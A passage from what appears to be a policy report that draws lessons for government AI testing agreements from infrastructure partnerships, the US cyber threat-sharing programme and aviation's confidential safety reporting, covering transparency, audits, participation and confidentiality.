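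The Dutch studies are small and qualitative, and they do not establish what greater openness achieves. Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen reviewed the evidence on that question in *25 Years of Transparency Research* and concluded that government transparency is effective at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption, but less effective at creating trust in government. It works only under some conditions, and researchers do not yet know enough about which ones matter.

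The financial benefits have little bearing on agreements that involve almost no public money. The finding on trust is more relevant, because a testing body that publishes its results mainly to reassure people may be disappointed. Valverde and Moore (2018), in *The performance of transparency in public–private infrastructure project governance*, question the common assumption that whatever promotes transparency also promotes accountability. For AI, a four-sentence notice that a journalist can understand may well do more for accountability than a heavily redacted contract.

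### Warnings of cyber attacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary exchange of cyber threat information between American companies and the federal government. Congress expected companies to worry about lawsuits and publicity, so it gave them legal protection for what they shared and exempted that information from freedom-of-information requests. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes on "indicators", such as the internet address from which an attack came. Companies could join through a related programme by signing a CRADA, one of the types of agreement also available for AI testing.

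DHS's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), has reviewed the service every two years. The totals below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that runs the service.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
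| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators depended on very few participants. According to The Record, it collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped sharing, citing unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 because a private cyber security platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that platform, the service would have looked about as weak as it had in 2023.

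The totals also appear to count many indicators twice. The 2017 figure adds 1.4 million indicators sent to federal agencies and 332,389 sent to private companies. But the federal figure already included the private one, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). The rises and falls in the totals are too large to be explained by double counting.

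For the 2020 audit, the inspectors asked 17 participants about the quality of what they received. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do about a threat, and six had to add information from other sources. Only five called the service effective or helpful. A company cannot tell from an internet address alone whether to block it, watch it or ignore it. AI developers would have the same difficulty if testers told them only that "the filter failed".

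Nearly all participants wanted to receive warnings, but only two of 188 shared indicators in 2017 and nine of 252 in 2018. Legal protection was evidently not enough to make companies share. The service had no dedicated staff in those years, and its manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. Participants asked for better training and an easier way to give feedback.

Developers may still be willing to share with AI testers. A company that sent an indicator mostly helped other companies, whereas a developer that submits a model gets a skilled attack on its own product and a report on what to fix. Five developers have already signed with CAISI. The low participation is more useful as a warning about what happens when a voluntary scheme gives companies too little in return, or when the government provides too few staff to run it.

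The auditors did not measure how many attacks the service prevented. For the 2025 audit they sought feedback from 135 participants and heard from ten, all private companies. The companies they interviewed found the service useful, but companies that like it may be more willing to talk. The agency was spending an average of $1 million a month on the service and had no approved plan for it after the Act's expiry date of 30 September 2025. Nine years after the service began, DHS OIG asked the agency to compare the service's costs and benefits.

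Congress had, however, ordered audits of the service in advance. The 2015 Act required inspectors general from seven parts of the government, including the Commerce Department, to report jointly to Congress every two years, as they did in the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*. These audits are why the public knows how far participation fell. As of May 2026, no statute had ordered similar audits of CAISI's agreements.

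However, regular audits did not fix the problems quickly. The inspectors pointed out the lack of context in 2017 and found it again in 2020. DHS OIG (2022) reported that the agency had made limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020. A September 2024 recommendation to recruit and retain more participants was still open a year later. In Bovens's terms, the agency had a forum to answer to, but the consequences were too mild to change much.

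### Several agencies with one task

Audits of cyber partnerships contain little information about duplication. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), agencies reported long-standing barriers to sharing threat information between 2016 and 2022. One planned remedy was to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of warnings held in classified systems. In 2023 GAO also recommended a review of whether agencies had the right mix of central and sector-by-sector sharing. That recommendation reflects a concern about overlapping channels, but it does not measure wasted work.

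DHS OIG (2021) examined cooperation between DHS, the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations. The agencies had agreed to work together under an action plan and memoranda from 2015 and 2018. DHS had made some progress, but the agencies had no reliable way to check whether they were cooperating. The auditors made five recommendations, including an implementation plan, central tracking of tasks with signed summaries when each was complete, performance measures, and an executive committee with regular meetings, according to HSToday.

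Those memoranda were between parts of one government and put no company's trade secrets at stake, so coordination between CAISI, AISI and several developers will probably be harder. Copying the central tracking and the signed summaries would make sense, since both could go into the shared log of a testing agreement. But the audit gives little support for merging testing bodies, because the recommendations concern unfinished tasks, not duplicated ones.

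Automated Indicator Sharing offers some support for having more than one source. Six participants added information from elsewhere because the government's version was incomplete. If an official had closed those other sources to save money, the participants would have had only the bare indicators.

### Confidential reports and crash investigations

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The crash helped persuade the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

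Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous mistakes and near misses to a system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for and NASA runs. The FAA can punish pilots, but NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

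Airlines run similar programmes under memoranda of understanding with the FAA and often a union. US law lets the FAA withhold safety information that people submit voluntarily if disclosure would discourage them from submitting more. The FAA can still publish summaries that do not identify anyone, and it can act on a danger that a report reveals.

This secrecy exists alongside compulsory rules. Aircraft makers need the FAA's approval to sell a new design, and operators have to report accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes, can demand evidence and publishes its findings. It may publish the relevant parts of a cockpit recorder transcript, but the law forbids it to release the recording.

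The evidence on effects is better in aviation than in the other fields, but still not conclusive. A joint team from government and industry reported that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team worked mainly from accident investigations at first and turned to voluntary data later, so voluntary reporting cannot explain the whole fall. Better warning equipment in cockpits also helped. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA was not getting the full benefit of the airlines' reporting programmes.

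Compulsory rules have failed too. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that employees had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved. The FAA had the legal power to approve or reject the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing to explain what the software did, much as AI testers rely on developers.

Pilots can report safety problems in confidence partly because a separate investigator will publish what happened if a plane crashes. Developers might cite aviation when they ask for strict confidentiality in testing agreements, but the comparison is fair only if they also accept the rest of that system, including public investigations. AISI, by contrast, wrote the public account of its own accident in July 2026, though it planned an outside review. A permanent investigator with power to demand records would make it easier to justify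 confidentiality for routine reports and near misses.

### How far these cases carry over

| | Private finance | Cyber threat sharing | Aviation reporting | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Over 700 British deals in 2018 | 105 in 2024 | Many airlines and thousands of pilots | Five developers with CAISI |
| How long a finding stays useful | Often years | Sometimes only hours | Often decades | Sometimes only weeks |
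| Public money for the companies | Large payments over decades | None for sharing | None for reporting | Little or none |
| Main danger of publication | Lost bargaining power or trade secrets | Attackers learn that someone has noticed them | Blame and lawsuits | Someone may copy a dangerous method |

Secrecy is harder to manage in AI testing than in aviation because there are few developers. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and leave a useful account of a near miss, but an anonymous finding about an AI model would often reveal its developer. If one developer left, the government could also lose access to some of the most capable models, just as the loss of one agency nearly emptied the cyber exchange.

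The infrastructure studies agree that the people who should judge a partnership often lack the information they need. They differ on whether this is inevitable, and the Dutch cases suggest that clear standards and monitoring can prevent much of it. In the cyber audits, the auditors knew what was wrong but could not get it fixed. AI testing is vulnerable to both problems. Its standards are unsettled, and because governments pay developers little, they cannot withhold payment from a developer that breaks its promises.

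None of these studies supports complete openness, but they differ on what secrecy achieves. The evidence from aviation supports the view that people report more when they are protected, yet companies in the cyber exchange had legal protection and mostly stayed silent. One likely reason is that pilots get something valuable for reporting, a good chance of avoiding punishment. A testing agreement should therefore offer more than confidentiality, such as quick, detailed findings that engineers can use.

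Older partnerships offer little guidance on findings that are dangerous to publish. The secrets in hospital contracts are mainly commercial, and cyber threat indicators, unlike methods for designing a pathogen, soon go out of date. The studies of commercial secrecy support publishing scores and broken promises, but they do not address whether to release such methods.

The evidence on duplication is the weakest, because none of these studies or audits compared the time companies lost to repeated requests with the errors a second reviewer caught. Even a reliable figure from road building might not apply to AI, because a road project can absorb a month of repeated paperwork more easily than a week-long test can.
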